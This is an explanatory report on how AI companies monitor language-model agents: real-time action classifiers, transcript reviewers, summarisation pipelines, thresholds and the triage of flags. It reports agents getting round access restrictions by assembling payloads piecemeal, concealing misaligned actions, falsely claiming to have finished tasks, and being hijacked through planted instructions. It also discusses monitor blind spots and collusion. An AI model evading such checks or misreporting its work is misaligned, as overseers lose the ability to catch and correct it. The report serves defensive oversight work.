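The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so designers set the first stage to flag generously. Anthropic's probe flags more than a hundred exchanges for each one that the whole system refuses. If the second stage can overrule the first, as in Anthropic's systems, it removes false alarms but also lets through some of the real cases that the first stage flagged.

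### Checks on an agent's actions

Agents' tool calls are well suited to real-time checks because software can hold a command until it has been checked. Judging whether the user permitted the command is harder, because the same command to delete a set of files may be exactly what the user asked for or a serious overreach.

Anthropic replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code with a classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing inside the project need no check, while most other actions go through two stages. The first stage gives a single yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding.

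The company tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something the user had not authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's wrongful blocks, but it also let through about 11% of the dangerous actions the first stage had caught. That trade may be acceptable for long sessions, because over 200 checked tool calls the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, while both stages together would wrongly block fewer than one on average. The 17% miss rate is rough, because nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded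 that something the user had said authorised it.

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision towards approval, or the tools' outputs, which may contain hostile text from outside. Including the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at recognising unauthorised actions. But without them, it can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

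OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses it can reach, and it must ask for approval to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent answers these requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent sees user messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but also sees more text that might mislead it. If the reviewing agent denies a request, it gives a reason, and the main agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user.

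Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for each of the other 720. Instead, the reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The 99% approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions, but not whether the 713 approved actions were safe. To test whether the reviewer catches unsafe actions, OpenAI used synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its task. When instructions planted in material the agent had read prompted the action, it denied 99.3% across three selected kinds of attack and 90.2% across all kinds, although OpenAI considers many of the additional misses too minor to block. Trębacz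 and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

One alternative is to have people approve actions, but data from Anthropic suggest that they do this badly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their usual approval prompts. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. They rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects than they were in a test environment. Still, the gap is large, and their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more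 prompts.

The same post compares the two companies' checks. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack each agent through planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's auto-review. With no check at all, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so Anthropic's classifier had almost nothing to stop and doesn't explain the difference. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran with full access, 19.03% succeeded, so auto-review appears to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has released a new version of auto-review since the test.

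Anthropic uses a more drastic check in its own tests of its models, after Claude's access to outside systems during such tests showed that one was needed. In August 2026, the company announced a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The announcement does not include error rates. A false alarm does little harm here because no customer is waiting and staff can repeat the test, so the company can set a lower threshold than it could in a product.

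During training, Anthropic uses a modified version of the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If every flag ended the task and removed the model's reward, training would favor any behavior that avoids flags, including misbehavior that is harder to notice.

### What passes a strict check

A false alarm in after-the-fact review takes up a reviewer's time, but in a real-time check it interrupts a user. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's cascade, 10 million queries a day would mean 5,000 refusals. If 1 query in 100,000 were dangerous, at most 100 of those refusals would be justified. The other 4,900 or more would probably not be spread evenly, since Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions. If all the refusals fell on a specialist 1% of traffic, people in that field would have 5% of their queries refused.

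Companies therefore set strict thresholds and mainly block harms that they consider serious and can describe in advance. The constitutional classifiers cover certain weapons, Google's probes cover cyberattacks, and Claude Code's classifier has more than twenty default rules. A new kind of misuse gets through until somebody notices it and writes a rule. Generating training examples from a new rule may be quick, but noticing the misuse depends on after-the-fact review, a user's complaint or an outside report, all of which involve delays.

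Harm that builds up gradually also tends to get through these checks, because no single step looks bad enough to block. In the Google DeepMind tests, the selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26.3% of conversations that turned malicious over several turns. A check that considers more steps should do better. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running agents that follows the agent's whole course of action and can pause the session and alert the user. This doesn't cover a project that someone divides among many sessions. To find patterns across an account, Anthropic relies on summaries of many interactions, which it can analyse only after those interactions have taken place.

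### When a block hides a pattern

A blocked attempt may be one of a long series, and another attempt in that series may get through. Suppose a check stops 99% of attempts of a certain kind, and one user makes 100 of them. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The check will not have flagged that attempt, so the company has nothing to direct a reviewer to the transcript unless it has kept a record of blocks, which would show up to 99 on the same account.

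The red-teaming results suggest that trails of blocked attempts can be long. With Anthropic's older classifiers, attackers found one serious weakness per 53,000 attempts on average. The classifiers must have blocked many of those attempts, so a company that counted blocks by account would have had plenty of warning before the first success.

Counting blocks also limits how many times a user can try. If the company suspends the user after the third block, the chance that any attempt succeeds falls from 63% to 3%. Coding agents have a similar safeguard. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Codex, according to OpenAI, stops after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The second count is needed because any result other than a denial resets the first.

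These limits apply to one session, or in Codex to one turn of the conversation, so they can't reveal an agent or user who makes two attempts a day for a month. They also alert the user, who may be absent or the source of the problem. When Claude Code runs unattended, reaching a limit ends the process instead of prompting the user, which may look like an ordinary crash to someone who later finds only a stopped job. Anthropic's classifier for its own tests avoids this by alerting a person at the first flag.

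A company can't do that for every refused chat message, but it can store each verdict and count them by account, across sessions. Honest users will sometimes reach the limit. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 queries has about a 1.4% chance of three or more wrongful blocks, and a chemist's chance is probably much higher. Repeated blocks are therefore a better reason to have a person review an account than to suspend it automatically.

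## Reviewing transcripts after the fact with models

A model that reviews recorded transcripts has more time than a real-time check, which usually has to decide within moments because a user or an agent is waiting. The reviewing model can therefore be large and slow, and it can read a suspicious command together with the steps that led to it and everything the agent did next. It can't prevent the command, so its value depends on how soon it finds a problem and whether the finding reaches a person.

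### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

OpenAI runs a reviewer of this kind on the coding agents its own staff use. These agents can reach some of the company's systems, read the code and documentation behind its safeguards, and in some cases try to change those safeguards. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports how the company described the system in March 2026:

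1. After a session ends, the model GPT-5.4 Thinking receives the full transcript, including the user's messages, the developer's standing instructions, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call with its output.
2. It looks for behavior that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules.
3. It gives the session a category and a severity level.
4. The system alerts people to suspicious sessions so that they can investigate.

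Presumably, the category helps decide who should look at the session, and the severity helps decide how urgently. Staff see only the sessions that the reviewer flags as problematic, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

In five months, the reviewer checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety-oversight and security-incident teams. That is roughly seven a day, few enough for a small team to read, and at most one session in 20,000 if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. But many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and Tarre gives no exact share, so the number of real problems is unclear.

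Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored. If OpenAI counts that share in sessions, up to 20,000 of every 20 million sessions could have gone unread. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local setups, so it is not a random sample, and custom setups may also lack other standard protections.

No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehavior such as coherent scheming (the sustained, deliberate pursuit of a hidden goal). This is reassuring only to the extent that the reviewer can detect such behavior, and OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much the reviewer misses in open-ended real traffic. If the reviewer had a 50% chance of detecting each scheming session, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three such sessions produced no alert. The reviewer got a perfect score in a separate test where an agent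 tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that this test was easier than real traffic in several respects.

The findings about ordinary misbehavior are more informative. In one case, an agent got the error message "Access is denied" and tried several ways to get around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong on its own. It eventually switched to a method that respected the restriction. Checking only the final method would have revealed nothing wrong, and a check on single commands might have passed each step. The attempt is much easier to see in the full transcript.

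OpenAI concluded that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Moderate alerts can be useful even when the agent did no damage, because they show staff which instructions to fix.

### The wording of the question

A model reviewer's findings depend heavily on the question in its prompt. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns about this, although it concerns a research tool and not a safety monitor. The tool, Anthropic Insights, has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation in a sample and then groups similar answers.

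If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small, and state it plainly, so the results overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong. Anthropic advises adding a "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to select conversations before asking about problems. It also found that the tool's descriptions sometimes assume the worst, partly because its prompt slightly favors descriptions that clearly name harmful behavior.

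A safety monitor that has to name the most concerning thing in each session would have the same tendency to exaggerate, which would add to the false flags people have to review.

If the question is too narrow, the reviewer may overlook misbehavior that nobody listed. thezvi wants Anthropic's internal monitors to have an extra category for anything the monitor can't explain, arguing that an odd session is worth reading even if it turns out not to be misaligned. Some evidence suggests that open-ended instructions help. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a monitor with a list of harms and an instruction to flag other clearly harmful use as well. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

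A good prompt therefore needs specific categories, a category for the unexplained and an easy way to report no findings. Putting the unexplained sessions in their own queue is also safer, because they will probably include many false alarms that could otherwise crowd out the flags for known dangers.

### How session length adds to the lag

Accounts of OpenAI's monitor differ on what happens within 30 minutes. Tarre says the system reviews sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. In a shorter description, OpenAI says the more serious cases go to human review within 30 minutes. The two accounts agree if the automated review and the alert both happen within that time. Neither account implies that a person has read the transcript by then. The 30 minutes are therefore part of the detection lag, and the review lag starts with the alert.

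They also leave out the time between the event and the end of the session. If a session lasts T hours, the concerning event happens t hours after the start, and the reviewer needs m hours once the session is over, then

detection lag = (T − t) + m.

If an event is equally likely to occur at any moment, the average lag is T/2 + m and the longest is T + m. The table compares a single scan at the end with hourly scans, assuming each scan takes the full 30 minutes.

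| Length of session | One scan at the end: average lag | One scan at the end: longest lag | Hourly scans: average lag | Hourly scans: longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| 1 day | 12.5 hours | 24.5 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| 3 days | 36.5 hours | 72.5 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |

Most coding sessions are probably short enough that the delay makes little difference. But an agent that works for a day or more is probably unwatched for much of that time, so the delay is longest in the sessions where a person is least likely to notice the problem first.

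Some sessions have no clear end. An agent may wait overnight for its user's reply, or wake up every hour to repeat a task. If the reviewer starts only when a session closes, it may never scan these sessions. The company also needs a rule that starts a scan while a session is still open, for example after an hour without activity or after a fixed number of steps.

Scanning a session at intervals while it runs solves both problems. The reviewer can't undo the steps it has read, but it can raise an alert so that somebody can stop the agent before it takes more. OpenAI has said that faster review would make its system more valuable for security and could eventually lead to checks before an action runs.

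The main difficulty is deciding how much of the earlier session to include in each scan. Hourly scans that reread everything would process 12.5 times as much text over a 24-hour session as a single reading, which is the same kind of waste as in a monitor that reads the full prompt at every call. Reading only the latest hour avoids this repetition but can miss an action whose meaning depends on an earlier step. The agent that assembled its payload piece by piece might have passed every such scan.

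Widening the gaps between scans is a partial solution. If the reviewer rereads everything so far at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 hours, it processes only 55 hours' worth of transcripts, about 2.3 times as much as a single reading. But something that happens just after the 16-hour scan won't be reviewed for almost eight hours.

A better compromise is to read each new hour with a short summary of what came before, then read the full transcript once at the end. This takes little more work than reading the whole transcript twice. The hourly scans can catch obvious trouble early, and the final reading gives the reviewer a second chance to catch problems that developed slowly or that the summaries left out.

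### Summaries of summaries

Some harm is visible only across many sessions, even when each transcript is complete. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

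A classifier that scores one request at a time can't tell these apart. If a single click gets a low score, 300 clicks get 300 low scores, and their average is low too. Hierarchical summarisation, the method that Sumers and colleagues published in 2025, keeps a description of each request instead of a number:

1. A model summarises each interaction (a prompt and Claude's response) in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language. The original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images.
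2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The prompt defines several tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns one. The tier helps decide which reports people review.

For a click farm, the first step might produce 300 short notes that Claude opened a page and clicked an advertisement. None of these notes is alarming alone. In the second step, the model can detect that the user visited hundreds of unrelated sites, always clicked the advertisement and never asked whether the page worked. A tester would more likely return to the same few pages and ask about errors.

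A reviewer at Anthropic starts with the report on the user. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations and may have picked the few that support its conclusion. If a harmful type of request makes up 10% of a user's interactions, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one such request. Confirmed violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

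To test the first step, members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, which came from both real use and deliberate tests. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor deficiencies.

Those figures are good enough for finding patterns. In a batch of 300 interactions, about 12 summaries would be too inaccurate and six too incomplete, but a click farm would still be obvious from the rest. The summaries are less reliable for catching a single decisive event, such as one purchase of explosives ingredients among 300 ordinary errands. The first summary may omit the purchase, or the second may leave it out as untypical. The 98% is also an average over a varied sample, so completeness could be lower for the unusual interactions that matter most.

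Summaries can also lose the detail that determines whether an action was acceptable. "The agent deleted old files" might describe routine cleanup or the loss of a colleague's work, depending on the exact command and what the user had permitted. A person judging the case therefore needs a link from each sentence of the summary to the original text.

The second step is harder to evaluate. Sumers and colleagues found its reports highly reliable in practice, and measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgments. However, the reviewers read the original interactions only if the report suggested a violation. If a report left out the harm, the reviewer would have judged the user harmless and the test would have counted this as correct, making the recall figure, which the post does not give, too high. A fair test would also need people to read original interactions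 from users whose reports suggested no violation.

Summarising by user can also miss abuse spread across accounts. A click farm that split its requests over 300 accounts would leave one harmless click in each report. Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, that finds patterns across accounts by grouping similar conversations from many users. Anthropic Insights works in much the same way and seems to be Clio's successor. In a 2026 pilot with outside researchers, each run covered about 250,000 conversations, and some of the groups revealed violations of Anthropic's rules.

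Insights is poor at detecting rare events. To protect privacy, it drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and its output never includes the conversations themselves. If one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, a run of 250,000 would contain two or three, probably too few to form a group that the tool would report. Insights is better suited to finding kinds of misuse that are already common but that no classifier covers.

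### Anthropic's second stage

Anthropic also uses summaries to narrow down the flags raised on agents its own staff use. According to Anthropic, the monitor of its coding agent raised about 10,000 flags a week in February 2026, far too many for people to read. A classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed those that matched common kinds of false alarm. The same model then summarised the remaining transcripts in stages, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 of the full transcripts.

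About one positive in 500 led to a person reading the original transcript. Serious cases were presumably more likely to be read, because the researcher could use the summaries to choose which transcripts to open. This makes the filter and the summaries as important as the monitor, but Anthropic had tested only the monitor. It caught 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts with subtle attacks, 82 of 83 attack transcripts from outside groups, and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include an attack.

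By the August report, both of Anthropic's monitors had a second stage of this kind, which filters out common false alarms and uses hierarchical summarisation to find the most concerning actions. rud.is writes that this stage surfaces the roughly 50 transcripts that researchers review each week. In the passage that thezvi quotes, 50 is only the number they read, so the stage may surface more. If the number depends on how much time researchers have, it would not rise in a week when the agents behaved worse.

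The August report evidently included a test of the second stage. thezvi reports that this stage reduced false positives by a factor of about 185 but also discarded many true positives, and in two cases most of them. This partly answers GovAI's criticism that Anthropic had published detection rates only for the first stage.

The example of 10 million transcripts a day, with 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, shows why a company might accept such losses. If the second stage keeps 40% of the true flags and one in 185 of the false ones, people would receive 36 true flags and 54 false ones. They would read 90 transcripts instead of about 10,090, and two in five of the flags would be true. But nobody would look at the other 54 true flags unless somebody checked what the filter removes.

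thezvi considers such losses tolerable if they are close to random and worrying if they follow a pattern. If an agent repeats the same misbehavior and each flag has an independent 40% chance of surviving, there is an 87% chance that at least one of four gets through. If the filter has learned to treat that kind of flag as a common false alarm, it may discard all four.

The filter's losses seem more likely to follow a pattern than to be random, because its purpose is to remove recognisable types of transcript. In February, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely tried to force changes into the main version of a code repository or used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. Most flagged actions of this kind may turn out to be harmless mistakes. A filter that learns to dismiss them would also dismiss a rare case in which an agent used the same method to do something worse.

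An employee of METR, an outside organisation, spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways past the pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about. This means the company knew of worse weaknesses, as thezvi realised after first taking the result as good news. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring and describes them only in the unredacted report. When it asked Mythos 5 and other models to guess the most important weaknesses, the models did not name these. This is mildly reassuring, though a model that intended to use a weakness would have reason not to mention it.

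### What model reviewers tend to miss

A reviewer that reads an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistakes, as happened in Anthropic's test with Mythos 5's upload from a supposedly simulated environment. But the reasoning is often the best evidence of what an agent intended, so removing it altogether would make intent harder to judge. The company could instead add a second reviewer that receives only the user's request, the tool calls and their results, and have a person check any session on which the two reviewers disagree. A reviewer that never saw the claim that the environment was simulated would have had less reason to dismiss the upload.

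Agents may also mislead a reviewer on purpose. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively concealed what they were doing. A customer who knows a model will summarise the conversation can also write text to influence the summary. Sumers and colleagues withheld their exact prompt to make this harder.

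Anthropic uses Claude to review Claude's transcripts, and OpenAI uses one of its models to review its other models' transcripts. The reviewer and the agent may therefore share a blind spot, such as a type of action that their common training taught both to treat as normal. People also worry that a scheming model would cover for a copy of itself. OpenAI's staff accept that such collusion is worth measuring, but they prefer strong reviewers for now because most of the misbehavior they see comes from agents that are too eager to finish a task. They also run several monitors on each session, including older models.

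A second reviewer helps more when its mistakes differ from the first's. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of concerning sessions and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, the joint rate is 5%, and if they miss exactly the same sessions, it stays at 10%. Two models from the same developer, with the same prompt, will probably have a joint rate closer to 10% than to 1%. A model from another developer would be more independent, but the company doing the monitoring would have to send it confidential transcripts or run it on its own machines.

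Long sessions add to these difficulties. Some transcripts exceed what a model can read at once, so the reviewer has to work with parts or summaries. Even when a transcript fits, a single bad step is harder to find among a thousand than among ten. High recall on short test transcripts may therefore be weak evidence of high recall on sessions that last a day. A company can check this by inserting the same planted attack into real transcripts of different lengths and comparing how often the reviewer finds it.

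Reasoning text may become less informative as developers train new models. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training. It found no clear evidence that this made the reasoning harder to monitor, but it expects that enough grading of this kind would.

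## Setting the threshold and ordering the flags

Most of the checks described so far give each transcript a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which a transcript is flagged. The threshold mainly determines how much people will have to read. In the earlier example of 10 million transcripts a day, 100 of them concerning, the check raised 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. The table shows what might happen if the company changed that check's threshold. Only the third row comes from the example; the others are illustrative.

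| Threshold | True flags | False flags | Daily review at ten minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 50 | 100 | 25 hours |
| Strict | 70 | 1,000 | about 180 hours |
| As in the example | 90 | 10,000 | about 1,680 hours |
| Loose | 97 | 100,000 | about 16,700 hours |

Going from the very strict to the strict setting requires about 8 hours of review for each additional true flag. The next step requires 75 hours, and the last requires more than 2,100. It therefore makes sense to lower the threshold until the flags fill the hours that reviewers have. If the company still finds too few of the concerning transcripts, it needs more reviewers or a better check, because a lower threshold would only lengthen the queue.

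### Recall at a fixed budget

Researchers often rate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen concerning transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC averages performance over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag more transcripts than any company could review.

Suppose detector A ranks 90 of the 100 concerning transcripts above every harmless one and places the other ten at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.95. Detector B ranks every concerning transcript above 98% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 2%, which is 200,000 transcripts a day. Its AUROC is 0.98. Reviewers who read the 10,000 highest-scoring transcripts would find at least 90 concerning ones with detector A and none with detector B.

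Real monitors show a milder version of this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work. Two monitors had almost the same AUROC (0.904 and 0.911) for detecting transcripts in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless. When each could flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts, one caught 78% of the harmful ones and the other caught 94%.

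Some monitors had no usable threshold. In other transcripts, the agent read a document or email containing planted malicious instructions. One monitor looked for harmful intent anywhere in the conversation, and even at its strictest setting it flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts, because they also contained the planted instructions, though the agent had refused to follow them. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, describes a related problem with coarse scores. So many legitimate sessions shared the highest score that the only threshold keeping blocks strictly below 1% would have blocked nothing. A company whose model reviewer scores transcripts from 1 to 10 can have equally few usable thresholds.

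Recall at a fixed review budget avoids most of this confusion, provided the budget is stated alongside it. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, the same system caught 26% of the fraud at a budget of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. The budget also has to be realistic. Researchers commonly allow a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, but in the example that would allow a million false flags a day.

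The budget also caps recall. If reviewers can read k transcripts and n are concerning, recall can't exceed k/n. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a study of how auditors search accounting records, gives an example with 336 irregular entries and a budget of 100. The maximum recall is then just under 30%, so a recall of 29% is close to the best possible.

Companies might prefer to publish the share of unreviewed transcripts that are concerning, which is always a flattering number. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that links it to recall. With b for the base rate, r for recall and v for the share of transcripts that people review,

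share of unreviewed transcripts that are concerning = b(1 − r) / (1 − v).

If people reviewed every flag in the example, this figure would be about one in a million. With no monitoring, it would be one in 100,000, which also sounds safe. Once the base rate and the budget are known, the figure adds no information beyond recall.

### What a second stage adds

Few companies could spend 1,680 hours a day on review. A company can keep the same threshold and, as Anthropic does, filter the flags through a second stage before people read them. Suppose this stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

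| | True flags | False flags | Review time | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 90 | about 10,000 | about 1,680 hours | 90% | 0.9% |
| Both stages | 81 | about 100 | about 30 hours | 81% | 45% |

Four people could read the remaining 181 flags in a working day. The removed flags included nine true ones, so the system now misses 19 of the 100 concerning transcripts instead of ten. This is still much better than the very strict threshold, which takes about as many hours and finds only 50.

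The calculation multiplies the rates of the two stages. Recall becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the false-positive rate becomes 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%. This holds only if the 1% is the second stage's false-positive rate on the first stage's false flags. Measuring that rate on ordinary traffic will probably give too low a figure, because the false flags are the harmless transcripts that look most harmful. For example, both stages may wrongly flag a security engineer's test of a break-in tool because it resembles a real attack.

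Even a weak correlation between the two stages' false alarms can greatly increase the review work. Suppose the second stage flags 1% of all harmless transcripts. With no correlation, 100 false flags would survive both stages. With a correlation of 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfect agreement, about 1,670 would survive, and review would take nearly 300 hours. Correlation may also help the second stage keep more than 90% of the concerning transcripts that the first stage caught, since those are probably the easier ones to detect, but this can save at most nine true flags.

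Language models' errors are often far more strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With an average correlation φ between the judges' errors, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

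k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes.

It is less clear how to find a second stage that makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more correlated errors, which suggests using another developer's model. But it also reports that more accurate models make more correlated errors, whoever developed them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing a judge with a second-stage arrangement gained 10 percentage points when their errors were least alike and 3 when they were most alike.

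None of these three studies tested safety monitors, and the last compared only six arrangements. Still, they suggest that a company should choose its second stage by testing the candidates on a labelled sample of its own flags, and should not assume that a different brand makes different mistakes.

### A light detector against model judges

The second stage doesn't have to be a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer it has sent a refund when the database has no record of one. Customers believe the agent, so nobody complains until later.

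The main data are 9,876 transcripts from a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with agents from eight model families. Comparing the final state of the database with the correct one revealed 1,730 failures. A search for typical phrases in the agents' closing messages classed 616 of these as false claims of success. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

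Advani trained a lightweight detector on the words and word pairs in the transcripts. The detector takes about a millisecond per transcript, while a language model takes about four seconds to read one and judge whether the agent completed the task. The table compares the detector with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five language models used as judges, when each flags the transcripts it scores as most suspicious.

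| Share flagged | Detector: recall | Detector: precision | Best judge: recall | Best judge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of success. They rated transcripts with phrases such as "successfully updated" as more complete, whether or not the agent had updated anything. Giving them the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't solve the problem.

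The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, however. The detector's figures apply to traffic in which 7% of transcripts are false successes, while the judges' figures apply to a much smaller set of about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Flagging 10% of that set means flagging 20 transcripts, so even a perfect judge would have a recall of only 21%.

The detector keeps its lead despite this problem. The published rates imply that the best judge flagged about 13% of the false successes and 8% of the real ones. On traffic with 7% false successes, the judge would find about 15% of them at a 10% flag rate, compared with 10% for random flagging. Its precision would fall from 58% to about 10%, so the judge's apparent advantage over the detector in precision comes from the test set.

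It is unclear how far the result extends beyond customer service. When Advani trained the detector on airline transcripts and tested it on the shop's, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.69 or less, from about 0.83 on unseen tasks in familiar domains. A simple version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. A similar detector worked well on a second benchmark, of coding agents that use personal apps, but it needed separate training and used the sequence of the agents' actions instead of their words. The judges are also older models, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

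The method faces two larger obstacles when misuse is rare. A company seldom has 50 confirmed examples of the behavior it most fears. The detector also flagged about 5% of real successes, which at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean roughly 7,500 false flags for each true one. The method suits a fault that happens often and produces regular patterns in the text. A company with such a fault should try a cheap detector before paying for a model reviewer.

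### Which flag to open first

After setting the threshold, a company still has to put the flags in order. If reviewers open them as they arrive, a nearly certain case of spam may come before a possible break-in. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking by

review value = r × c × h / q,

where r is the estimated probability that something is wrong, c expresses how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is the severity and q is the cost of the review. They wrote the formula for checking a model's answers before users see them, but its factors apply equally to flagged transcripts.

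The probability is easy to get wrong because a detector's score is not a probability. In the example, the average flag has a 0.9% chance of being real, and a score of nine out of ten from the model reviewer does not raise that to 90%. Past verdicts can be used to convert the score into a probability. If 20 of the last 500 flags with that score were real, a new one has about a 4% chance. Multiplying the unconverted score by severity gives a number with no clear meaning.

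The formula also has no term for time, although some harms grow while a flag waits. Let p be the probability that the flag is real, g the harm that each hour of delay would add if it is, and q the hours needed for review. If a reviewer opens flag A before flag B, B waits q(A) hours longer, at an expected cost of p(B) × g(B) × q(A). The reverse order costs p(A) × g(A) × q(B). It is therefore better to open A first if its value of

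p × g / q

is higher than B's.

Suppose flag A concerns a spam account. It is 80% likely to be real, in which case the account adds one unit of harm an hour, and it takes ten minutes to review. Flag B concerns an agent that is still running and may be deleting files. It is only 10% likely to be real, but the agent would then add 50 units an hour, and the review takes 20 minutes. Multiplying the probability by the hourly harm and dividing by the review time in hours gives 4.8 for A and 15 for B, so the reviewer should open B first despite its lower probability.

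Nobody can measure harm this precisely, so in practice a company would sort flags into a few levels of severity and urgency. The calculation mainly shows that reviewers should often check a live session before a finished one.

Reviewing a finished session can't undo a data theft, but it can still lead the company to cancel the stolen password, warn the victim and close the security gap. If c measures only whether somebody can reverse the original action, serious incidents that are already over will always rank at the bottom.

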